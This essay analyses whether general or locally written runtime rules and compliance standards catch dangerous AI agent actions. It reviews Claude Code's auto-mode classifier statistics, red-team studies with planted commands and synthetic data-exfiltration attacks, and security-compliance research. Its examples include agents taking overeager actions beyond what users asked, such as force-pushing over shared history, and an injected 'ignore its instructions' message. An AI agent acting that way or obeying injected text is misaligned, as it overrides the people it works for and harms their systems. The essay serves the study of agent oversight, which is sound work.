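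Such durable rules are often vague, which makes them harder to apply. The title of one AIUC-1 requirement, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", leaves a company to work out which calls are unsafe. PCI DSS 4.0 partly addresses this problem. For most requirements, it states an objective, a standard way of meeting it, and the steps an assessor follows to test that method. A company with a mature security programme can use a different method if it documents its reasons and an assessor confirms that the method meets the objective.

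A refund standard could follow the same pattern. Its objective would be that no agent pays a refund above the operator's limit without approval, and the standard method would be a gateway that holds the credential for the payment service. An assessor would test this by requesting a refund one dollar above the limit, first through the gateway and then directly from the payment service. Both attempts should fail. The second would catch an operator that, like Knight Capital, had set a limit without connecting it to every route.

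The assessor could still approve a limit of $1 million, as long as the gateway enforced it. An association could help the assessor judge the amount by collecting its members' limits and fraud losses, but competing shops may be reluctant to share them, and a small association may have too few members for a useful comparison.

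## Do general rules catch dangerous actions in a particular deployment?

Vendors who sell rule packs assume that a dangerous action looks much the same in every company, just as an association's figures on refund limits help a new shop only if shops resemble one another. If so, whoever has seen the most dangerous actions should write the rules. Operators reply that the danger of an action depends on where it happens, and that they know their own deployments best.

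Measuring the rules' recall (the share of dangerous actions they catch) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions they wrongly flag) would go a long way toward settling this question. If rules written elsewhere keep a high recall and a low false-positive rate when a company installs them unchanged, vendors and industry bodies are right. If they do badly, and the company's own knowledge improves them while more general rules do not, operators are right. The cleanest test would run a vendor's rules and a security team's own rules on the same live traffic. None of the studies below did that, but each tests part of the question.

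Recall and the false-positive rate both matter because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, ten of them dangerous. Rules with a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly stop about 40 harmless calls. At a false-positive rate of 4%, they would wrongly stop about 400.

### Auto mode on Anthropic's own traffic

Anthropic itself reported the 83% and 0.4% rates in March 2026 for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier applies the vendor's written rules. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking, and then reasons about whatever it flagged.

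| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. A bank might prefer the first stage alone and put up with the interruptions, but Anthropic chose one balance for everybody.

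The 17% amounts to only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would overwrite shared history with a force push. A longer list of dangerous commands would not have helped, because force pushes were already on the list.

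All the real actions in these tests came from Anthropic's staff, so the vendor that wrote the rules was also the operator. The results are weak evidence of how well the rules would work at a company with different habits.

There is little evidence from other companies. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. False alarms alone could produce that figure, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful denial in a session of 26 calls is 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%. Somebody would have to check the denials to find out whether they were correct.

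### A thousand testers and one planted command

For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

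| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Fatigue explains only part of the difference, because testers blocked only about 17% of commands even early in a session. Their rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level.

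This is strong evidence against relying on individuals to approve commands one at a time, but much weaker evidence that vendors know better than operators what is dangerous. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so people could recognise the danger without knowing the company, and general rules should do best in such cases. The testers also had no local knowledge and nothing of their own to lose. They may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, in which case they would normally do even worse.

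A security team, by contrast, can spend a week writing and testing one rule, which then works the same way on the first command and the five-hundredth. The study did not test any such rules.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The users were doing their own work, so an unfamiliar environment cannot explain the difference. But they had chosen their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

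### The rules that users write for themselves

In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had their own rule for running shell commands without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. Allowing a whole language is hardly narrower than allowing any command, since a Python script can delete a folder or upload a password file. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule, but even if they cover only rule writers, about half of that group had allowed almost anything.

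Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

These users were mostly trying to stop a program from interrupting them, so we can infer little from their rules about what they knew of their companies' systems. A security team has different incentives, because the prompts don't interrupt it and it may have to explain an accident. Anthropic published no results for the prohibitions that administrators set, so we can't tell from its data whether security teams write better rules.

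According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands. This is only one customer, and the account comes from the vendor's announcement. Anthropic still recommends in the same announcement that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### When a harmful command looks harmless

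Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested whether an author could fix general rules by writing more of them. Yang started with 170 fixed rules that already covered cloud accounts, databases and other common targets. The rules gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 test actions of a familiar kind, but on 48.1% of 189 actions assembled independently of the rules. In the independent set, they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones.

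Yang then wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud services by hand, using separate examples of the same kinds of threat, and ran it on the 189 actions. Accuracy rose to 56.1%, and the share of dangerous actions missed fell to 33.3% with no added false alarms. But the pack did not improve results in three of the eight categories. The last column gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 when it judged the same actions.

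| Category | Original rules | With the cloud pack | Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and credentials | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Systems that build and release software | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| System configuration files | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Commands that leave lasting changes | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Installing software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
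| Monitoring, with tricky harmless cases | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | 48% | 56% | 85% |

One of Yang's examples explains the failures. Kubernetes runs programs across many servers, and the command "kubectl get secret" retrieves the passwords and keys stored in it. An engineer's agent might run the command to find out why a service can't log in to its database, and a hijacked agent might run it to steal the password. Because the text is identical in both cases, any rule that matches patterns in the text must either block both agents or allow both.

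The shop has the same problem with refunds. A request to refund $60 looks the same whether the kettle arrived broken or the customer is lying. To tell the two cases apart, a rule needs information from outside the request, such as a photograph of the kettle or the customer's history of claims.

The extra pack improved results by 13 points for outgoing traffic and 12 points for software-building systems, both of which Yang classes as dependent on intent. These gains don't fully fit Yang's conclusion that fixed rules can't deal with such threats, however many rules somebody writes.

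The judge's score also complicates the operators' case, because Opus 4.8 was right 85% of the time without information about any particular company. It must have used clues in the actions themselves, such as where the data was going, since it could not have done better than a pattern if the harmful and harmless actions had all been identical. AgentTrust is therefore stronger evidence against fixed patterns than against vendors, who can ship a judge as easily as a list of patterns.

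The test could not fully measure local knowledge, because there was no company to ask for the right answers. A second annotator labelled the actions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That suggests an outsider could work out most of the answers from the text. A real company would have more cases where sensible outsiders disagree. The test was also small, with about 24 actions per category, and used no live traffic.

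### Local facts that software can look up

Some of the information that distinguishes a harmful action from a similar harmless one is recorded somewhere. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. An upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

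Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The vendor's general rule worked better once software supplied the local fact, and no customer had to write a rule for this.

The operator doesn't have to supply facts that software can look up, such as whether a repository is public or which card paid for an order. Software usually can't look up why an engineer's agent is requesting a password, unless the company makes its staff open a ticket first and lets the rule check for one.

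### Writing down where a rule stops

Some apparent failures of general rules are caused by their wording. In Beno's test of 28 plain-English rules on 2,643 synthetic tool calls, adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised Jev 1.14's recall from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Rule writers normally expect a tradeoff between these two measures. Both improved here because the short definitions had not made clear where each rule stopped.

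The gain held when a different model wrote the additions. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ones behind those figures, and GPT-6 independently wrote another set. Neither had seen the test cases. With GPT-6's additions, Jev's recall was 97.8% and it interrupted 4.4% of the harmless actions. The examples also served as more than a list of forbidden commands, since Jev did just as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with descriptions of what they do. Six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points of recall with that change.

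The improvement also carried over to 16 new scenarios. Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and it needlessly interrupted four of 60 harmless actions, down from 15.

A vendor, an operator or a model can learn to state what a rule excludes as well as what it covers. Suppose the shop tells its agent not to offer compensation. A better rule would add that the agent may explain the returns policy but may not offer a discount code. Anyone can see that the first version is vague, but only the shop can decide whether a discount code counts as compensation.

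Beno's scores exclude questions that could not be answered from the tool call alone, such as whether a remote repository belonged to the project. These and other exclusions made up 1.5% of the labels in the main test. The 98.2% score therefore applies only to questions that need no local facts. Because the calls were synthetic, the 1.5% does not show how often such questions come up in a real company.

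Long, specific policies are also hard for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models custom safety policies averaging about 20 rules each and asked which rules a chatbot conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also relied on invented concepts.

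The scoring is strict, so a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right only about 54% of the time. The decline is more informative than the starting point, because operators' policies are full of exceptions and in-house terms. The test covered conversations, not agents' actions, but it suggests that an operator can know exactly what it wants and still write a policy that a model applies badly.

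### What security teams do with bought rules

Companies have bought general rules for network security for decades. In a network intrusion detection system, each rule describes a known attack, and the system alerts an analyst when traffic matches a rule. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied about 130,000 of these rules at a security provider that monitored hundreds of networks. The provider, identified as Fox-IT in NCC Group's *Ruling the rules*, used three commercial rule sets and one that it wrote itself.

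About 85% of the rules never produced an alert, and 0.5% of them produced 80% of all alerts. A rule that never fires may still be useful, because the event it is meant to catch may not have happened. Some of these rules were also probably added after the alert records ended in 2018. But analysts judged only 1.2% of the recorded alerts worth investigating.

The provider's own rules did better than those of the two commercial suppliers. They made up about 3% of the rules but appeared in 27% of the genuine incidents. On average, 74% of the incidents involving one of these rules were genuine, compared with 68% and 65% for the suppliers' rules. The comparison slightly favors the provider, because it wrote its rules for threats it thought the suppliers had missed.

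The findings of Vermeer and colleagues also don't clearly favor operators. The provider saw traffic from hundreds of clients, as a vendor does, but it also investigated the alerts that its rules produced. Its developers heard about false alarms that reached the investigation stage, and the rules that caused them received about twice as many updates as rules that had appeared only in genuine incidents. The provider did not change the commercial rules, and its alerts did not influence how the suppliers updated them. These findings are a reason to want rules written by people who see how those rules perform, whether they work for a vendor or an operator.

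For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations about how they manage such rules. The interviewees treated commercial sets as "starter packs" that cover common threats but produce a lot of noise. The supplier's next update would undo any edits to a noisy rule, so they often had to either keep a rule that didn't fit or switch it off, and they usually switched it off.

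In one case, a supplier decided that any use of SMB1, an old protocol for sharing files, should count as malicious. This was reasonable as general advice because attackers can exploit SMB1, but many companies still used it for ordinary work. One interviewee said the rule "broke everything", and alerts flooded the security team as soon as it went live.

A false alarm does more harm when the system blocks traffic than when it only alerts an analyst. One organisation in the study avoided commercial rules because its system blocked traffic automatically. Runtime rules for agents often block actions too, so a shop that installs a purchased rule pack may learn about a bad rule from customers whose refunds it blocked.

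Local tuning has its own bias toward fewer alerts, and an operator's knowledge of its business doesn't prevent it. Of the 17 interviewees, 16 mentioned false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Analysts deal with every false alarm but may never learn of an attack that no rule caught, so they have much more reason to make a rule alert less often than to make it catch more. Claude Code's users did much the same when they wrote rules to stop the prompts.

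Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, used 30 million alerts from two customers of another provider to look for features of a rule that create needless work. Rules that matched a broad characteristic to catch more variants of an attack created significantly more needless work. So did rules that didn't limit repeated alerts or distinguish a successful attack from a failed attempt. Most of the rules the provider acquired from outside probably lacked exceptions and limits on repetition. A rule's author can add some of these without knowing the customer, much as Beno's counterexamples required no knowledge of a company. Exceptions for a customer's unusual but legitimate software have to come from the customer. The data include only 42 confirmed incidents, so they are better evidence about needless alerts than about missed attacks.

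### Which rules travel

How well a rule works in a different deployment depends on what information is needed to apply it, so the evidence does not favour one side for all rules.

| Kind of rule | Does it travel? | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks an action that is harmful in nearly every company | Yes | Deleting the entire order database |
| Matches the wording of known attacks | Yes, until attackers reword them | A message telling the agent to ignore its instructions |
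| Compares an action with a fact that software can look up | The wording travels, but each deployment has to supply the fact | Refunding only the card that paid |
| Depends on a purpose or preference that only the company knows | No | Deciding whether an $899 refund needs a second opinion |

Vendors have the strongest case for writing the rules in the first two rows, though Agent Threat Rules caught none of the reworded attacks in two of its test sets. In the third row, a vendor or an industry body can write the rule once, but it will fail wherever nobody has connected it to the right database. Most of the disagreement about expertise concerns the fourth row, where a vendor could not learn what this shop wants even from a perfect record of attacks on other shops.

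The mistakes Anthropic found most often in March don't fit neatly into any row. They depended on whether something a user had said authorized what the agent was about to do, which neither a vendor nor a security team can know in advance. A company can avoid the question by prohibiting the action outright, even if a user requests it. But then an engineer with a good reason to force-push has to do it by hand or ask an administrator.

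## Do security benchmarks and compliance frameworks reduce harm?

A rule can catch most dangerous actions in a test and still do little to reduce how often companies are harmed, because someone may switch it off or attackers may bypass it. Agents are too new for good data on losses with and without shared rules, but card payments, hospitals and the electric grid have had such rules for years. Regulators and industry bodies cite these sectors as proof that shared rules work, while critics answer that compliance is not the same as security. Lynch (2018), in *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity*, reported both views among practitioners, some of whom considered the frameworks only a good first step.

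Testing either claim is difficult because companies that follow a framework also differ from other companies in their size, budgets and attitude to risk.

### Gaps in a perfectly followed standard

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three American standards line by line. The standards were PCI DSS 3.2 for card payments, NERC's CIP-007-6 for the electric grid, and Publication 1075 of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which covers agencies that hold federal tax data. The researchers assumed an organisation followed each standard perfectly and did nothing else, then looked for the security problems that would remain. They rated each problem by how likely it was and how much damage it could do, and asked four outside experts to check a sample.

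| | IRS Publication 1075 | PCI DSS 3.2 | NERC CIP-007-6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |
| Problems | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| Extremely high risk | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| High risk | 13 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| Moderate risk | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| Low risk | 34 | 16 | 10 | 60 |
| Confirmed by experts | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 9 | 36 of 49 |

The experts called ten of the other problems plausible and rejected three.

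Many of the problems were omissions. PCI DSS applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could leave neighbouring systems open to attackers and still pass. It also set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in penetration tests. NERC's standard did not require utilities to test software patches before installing them on live systems that supply power. One IRS rule made security worse by requiring people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Two PCI DSS checks applied only to companies that already had a particular safeguard, so a company without the safeguard could not fail them.

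These are weaknesses in the standards' text, and Stevens and colleagues did not count breaches. An organisation may also do more than its standard demands. New York City's security staff, who checked the IRS problems, had an automatic alert for new devices on their network, which removed one of the weaknesses. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) later studied organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. The NERC expert, who had helped write the grid standards, thought other NERC documents covered some of the gaps in CIP-007-6, but had also audited facilities that did only what the standard said.

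The standards' owners responded very differently. The IRS sent only automated replies to the researchers' nine messages over three months. The group revising PCI DSS extended its safeguards to the whole network in the draft of version 4 and considered the comments on ambiguous wording. For NERC, the expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups, though the next revision was years away. None of the three standards had a regular channel for reporting a security problem in its text. The organisations that run public databases of software flaws replied that compliance documents were outside their scope.

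### Voluntary and compulsory spending in hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence on outcomes because US law requires them to disclose breaches. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013) describes a study of 2,386 US hospitals over five years. That study, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), separates proactive investments, which hospitals made before a breach, from reactive ones, which they made afterwards. It then uses a statistical model to relate each kind of investment to hospitals' breach rate.

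Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower at hospitals under no external legal pressure, but only about 1% lower at hospitals under such pressure. Reactive spending had no detectable effect in either group. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones, which seems to support the critics of compliance.

The same model also contains a result that favours regulators. For a hospital that spent nothing on security, legal pressure was associated with a breach rate about 79% lower. This advantage shrank as spending rose, because each unit of spending achieved less under legal pressure. The estimated difference between the effects of voluntary and compulsory spending is also only just distinguishable from chance.

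Kwon and Johnson did not randomly assign hospitals to invest early or late. They corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for every difference between hospitals. A hospital with a capable head of security might buy protection early and also prevent breaches in ways that don't appear in its budget. A hospital that buys software only because the law requires it may get little from the purchase, but might have bought nothing without the law. The lower return on compulsory spending therefore doesn't mean that repealing the requirement would help.

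Compliance may matter most for hospitals that start with the weakest security. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and a method meant to separate the effect of compliance on breaches from the effect of breaches on compliance. They found that compliance did not affect actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. But the consultancy Kroll, in *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, summarises their work as showing that compliance improved the protection of patients' data in the hospitals with the worst security. This makes sense if the hospitals with good security were already doing what the rules required.

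A third study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), comes closer to isolating cause. Hospitals had to attest that they met certain standards, including some on security, to receive federal payments for adopting electronic records. The study matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed over time. The hospitals that attested had fewer external breaches at first but did not improve further the next year. Their accidental internal breaches rose in the short term and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

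Some of this variation may come from how seriously hospitals take their own controls. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices substantively from those that adopt them symbolically, and argue that this affects how much they benefit. An auditor who checks only whether a hospital owns security software would not see the difference.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

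The most impressive figures come from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the UK government launched in 2014. It has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a company assesses itself and an assessor reviews the answers. The "Plus" level adds independent tests.

The reported effect of Cyber Essentials certification on insurance claims has grown with each announcement. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. A year later the figure was 80% fewer claims, and by 2024 it was 92%. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister responsible said this proved that the scheme improves security. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive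 Summary 2023/2024* (2024), from the company that runs the scheme, repeats the 92% figure without explaining the calculation.

The 80% figure has the clearest basis. It compares certified and uncertified organisations that held the same insurance policy in 2022, according to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Comparing organisations with the same policy removes some differences between the two groups. But the evaluation doesn't give the number of claims, and if certified organisations made only a handful, one or two more would change the percentage substantially.

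The certified firms also chose to be certified. In Pye Tait's surveys of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, the holders were more worried about attacks (5.8 on a ten-point scale, against 3.7). About three quarters of the holders had taken precautions beyond the five controls, and many thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 policies and careless firms make five. If all certified firms were careful and nearly all uncertified firms were careless, certified firms would make about 80% fewer claims even if certification had no effect.

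That is an extreme case, and other evidence suggests that the controls do some good. About 35% of holders first sought a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them did so out of caution. If these firms also made far fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, self-selection would be a much weaker explanation, but Pye Tait did not report their claims separately.

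The wealth manager St James's Place required the Plus certificate across its network of advisers and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the certificate was compulsory, the drop can't be explained by more careful advisers choosing to get it, but the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, took 200 random software flaws from a public database and checked which could affect four small British firms. Of the 137 that could, the controls would have fully countered 95 (69%) and partly countered 40 (29%). Pye Tait cites an earlier version of this research as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of such flaws, but that figure includes partial protection. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have had to wait for a software vendor to release a fix. The researchers also assumed that the firms applied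 the controls almost perfectly, and considered only remote attacks with widely available tools.

The controls therefore probably reduce common attacks on the firms that adopt them, but by how much is uncertain. Their national effect is limited because few firms join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

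Insurance data can also suggest which controls matter most. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, by replacing insecure default settings and switching off unneeded functions, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. The CIS Benchmarks describe how to do this hardening, so the finding is some of the best evidence in their favour. But companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, which may explain some of the difference.

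Insurance itself makes it harder to separate the effects of individual controls. In a 2024 survey cited by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, nearly all organisations that bought a cyber policy also invested in their defences to get better terms. If they made several improvements together, we can't tell from their claims which one worked. Some comparisons also come from vendors. Adam's *ROI の定量化*, a Japanese edition of an article from the security company Sophos, reports that customers whose systems were monitored by an outside team claimed 97.5% less on average than those with only protective software on their devices. Sophos sells that monitoring, and the figure measures the size of claims, not how often companies were attacked.

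### Certified companies that were breached

In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target complied with PCI DSS. Thieves broke into its systems that November and went on to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009, it discovered that thieves had taken card data. Prosecutors later put the number of cards at 130 million.

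Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. Ellen Richey, a senior Visa executive, said that month that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. On this view, Heartland and Target had let their security lapse after their audits, and the standard had not failed.

Lapses are common. Stevens and colleagues describe organisations that prepare for an audit and then neglect security until the next one. But Richey's claim cannot be tested if investigators judge a company's compliance only after they know about the breach. Investigators have reason to search a breached company's systems much more thoroughly than an ordinary auditor would, and Stevens and colleagues count 851 controls in PCI DSS 3.2 where they could find a lapse. If a company meets each control 99.9% of the time and lapses are independent, the chance that it meets all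 of them at any given time is 0.999⁸⁵¹, or about 43%. More than half of such companies would therefore be out of compliance at any given time, whether or not anyone attacked them.

Actual compliance among online shops appears to be lower still. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) reports that 86% of 1,203 scanned shopping websites had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. If breached companies were no worse than these websites, there would be a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) that ten in a row had a violation. A forensic team with access to a company's internal systems would find more violations than an outside scan, which makes an unbroken record of non-compliance even less surprising.

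A breach can also change how people judge compliance. In Kwon and Johnson's study of 243 hospitals, breaches lowered perceived compliance in the hospitals with mature security. A fair test of Richey's claim would require recording each company's compliance before any breach, or having assessors examine breached and unbreached companies equally closely without knowing which were which.

Even if true, the claim would be a poor defence of certification. A bank that relies on a shop's certificate wants to know whether the shop is secure today. If certified companies often lapse within weeks, the bank can learn little from the certificate, even if the standard is sound.

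A more useful test is whether the required controls would have stopped a particular attack. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 breaches from a security provider's incident reports. For each breach, they drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have interrupted them. They found that the Cyber Essentials controls could stop most of the attacks at the first stage. Once attackers were further inside, companies also needed measures outside the scheme, such as backups, monitoring and staff training.

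This method also relies on hindsight, since the researchers already knew each attacker's route. The sample contains only breaches, so it can't show how many attacks the controls stopped elsewhere. But the method ties each control to a step in an attack, so a critic can dispute the reasoning case by case.

### From fixed settings to a stream of actions

The older frameworks mostly specify how a system should be set up, and an auditor can check the same setting months later. Agents have settings like these too. The shop decides which tools its agent can use, where to keep the login for the payment service, and whether every payment has to pass through the gateway. The evidence on hardening and Cyber Essentials applies best to these choices. PocketOS got one of them wrong when it left a powerful token where its agent could find it.

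The evidence applies much less well to rules about individual actions. Such and colleagues tested defences against outsiders who exploit software flaws, and deliberately left out insiders and people tricked into helping an attacker. An agent that refunds the wrong customer is more like a careless or deceived employee, because it already has permission to use the payment tool. The study of hospital attestation found no link with malicious insider breaches and mixed results for accidental ones. The Cyber Essentials findings therefore don't support a claim that shared action rules would cut agents' mistakes by 80% or 92%.

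These studies also did not measure how much legitimate work the controls prevented. That hardly matters for a minimum password length, which delays each employee by a few seconds. But a runtime rule can block a legitimate refund every few minutes, so fewer losses alone would not show that the rule was worth having.

The gap between an audit and an accident is likely to be a bigger problem for agents. Target's certificate was about two months old when the thieves got in, and a vendor can replace an agent's model in less time. AIUC-1's quarterly tests would shorten the gap, but a model released the day after a test could still run for nearly three months before the next one. Badva and colleagues' finding about backups also holds for agents, since no set of rules will anticipate every mistake. Railway's delay on deletions serves the same purpose as backups.

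One advantage of runtime rules over the older standards is that an enforcement point can record, as the agent acts, each verdict and the version of the rule behind it. If the operator keeps this log where nobody can alter it, an investigator can check whether a rule was working when the harm occurred, without relying on a judgment made afterwards.

Vendors could also produce better causal evidence than exists for the older frameworks. They already release some rules in stages, so they could randomly choose which customers receive a new rule first and compare the two groups' losses until the rest receive it. This would require many customers because serious losses are rare. If one shop in 100 suffered a major refund fraud each year and a rule halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 shops in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor could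 run a trial of that size, but an association of a few hundred retailers would have too few members.

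## Whose interests the rules serve

A large vendor that ran such a trial would also decide whether to publish the result. If the new rule stopped no fraud but made the product look safer, the vendor would have a reason not to publish. Operators, regulators and industry bodies could also shape a rule to serve their own interests. People often call this capture when they have shown only that somebody profited.

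The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase itself. Part of the reasoning is that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule costs a million shoppers $1 a year each and earns five vendors $200,000 each. Each vendor can afford a lobbyist to defend the rule, but a shopper who fought it would save only $1 a year.

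An anniversary essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. If nearly all regulation served industry, calling a particular rule captured would tell us little about it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Under their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, an accuser has to show three things:

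1. what the public interest requires
2. that the regulation repeatedly departs from it in the industry's favour
3. that the industry intended the departure and acted to bring it about

The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured rule still helps the public, though less than it should, while a strongly captured one is worse than no rule.

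Carpenter and Moss were writing about regulators. A vendor or operator that writes its own rules has no regulator to capture, so the test has to compare those rules with the law or their stated purpose.

### Vendors and the pull toward fewer interruptions

Customers dislike interruptions, so a vendor can gain by loosening its rules. Anthropic loosened one when it let Claude Code push changes to a project's default branch, which weakened the code review that the rule was meant to protect. The commercial incentive gives Anthropic a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that it put sales ahead of safety, and its data on auto mode suggest that fewer prompts can coincide with less harm.

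A vendor can also profit from unbiased rules if they make it harder for customers to switch. The shop's $100 refund policy is written in Cedar, an open language, but it names AWS's gateway and uses AWS's label for the refund tool. A shop with 60 such policies would have to rewrite and retest them all before moving to another vendor. A vendor that sells both agents and gateways might also trust its own tools by default while subjecting a rival's to extra checks. An outsider could test for that by making the same request through both vendors' tools.

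### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sometimes the vendor wants stricter limits than the customer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts one such dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

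The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The US typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from countries it views as adversaries, and Anthropic says it received the label for disagreeing with the administration.

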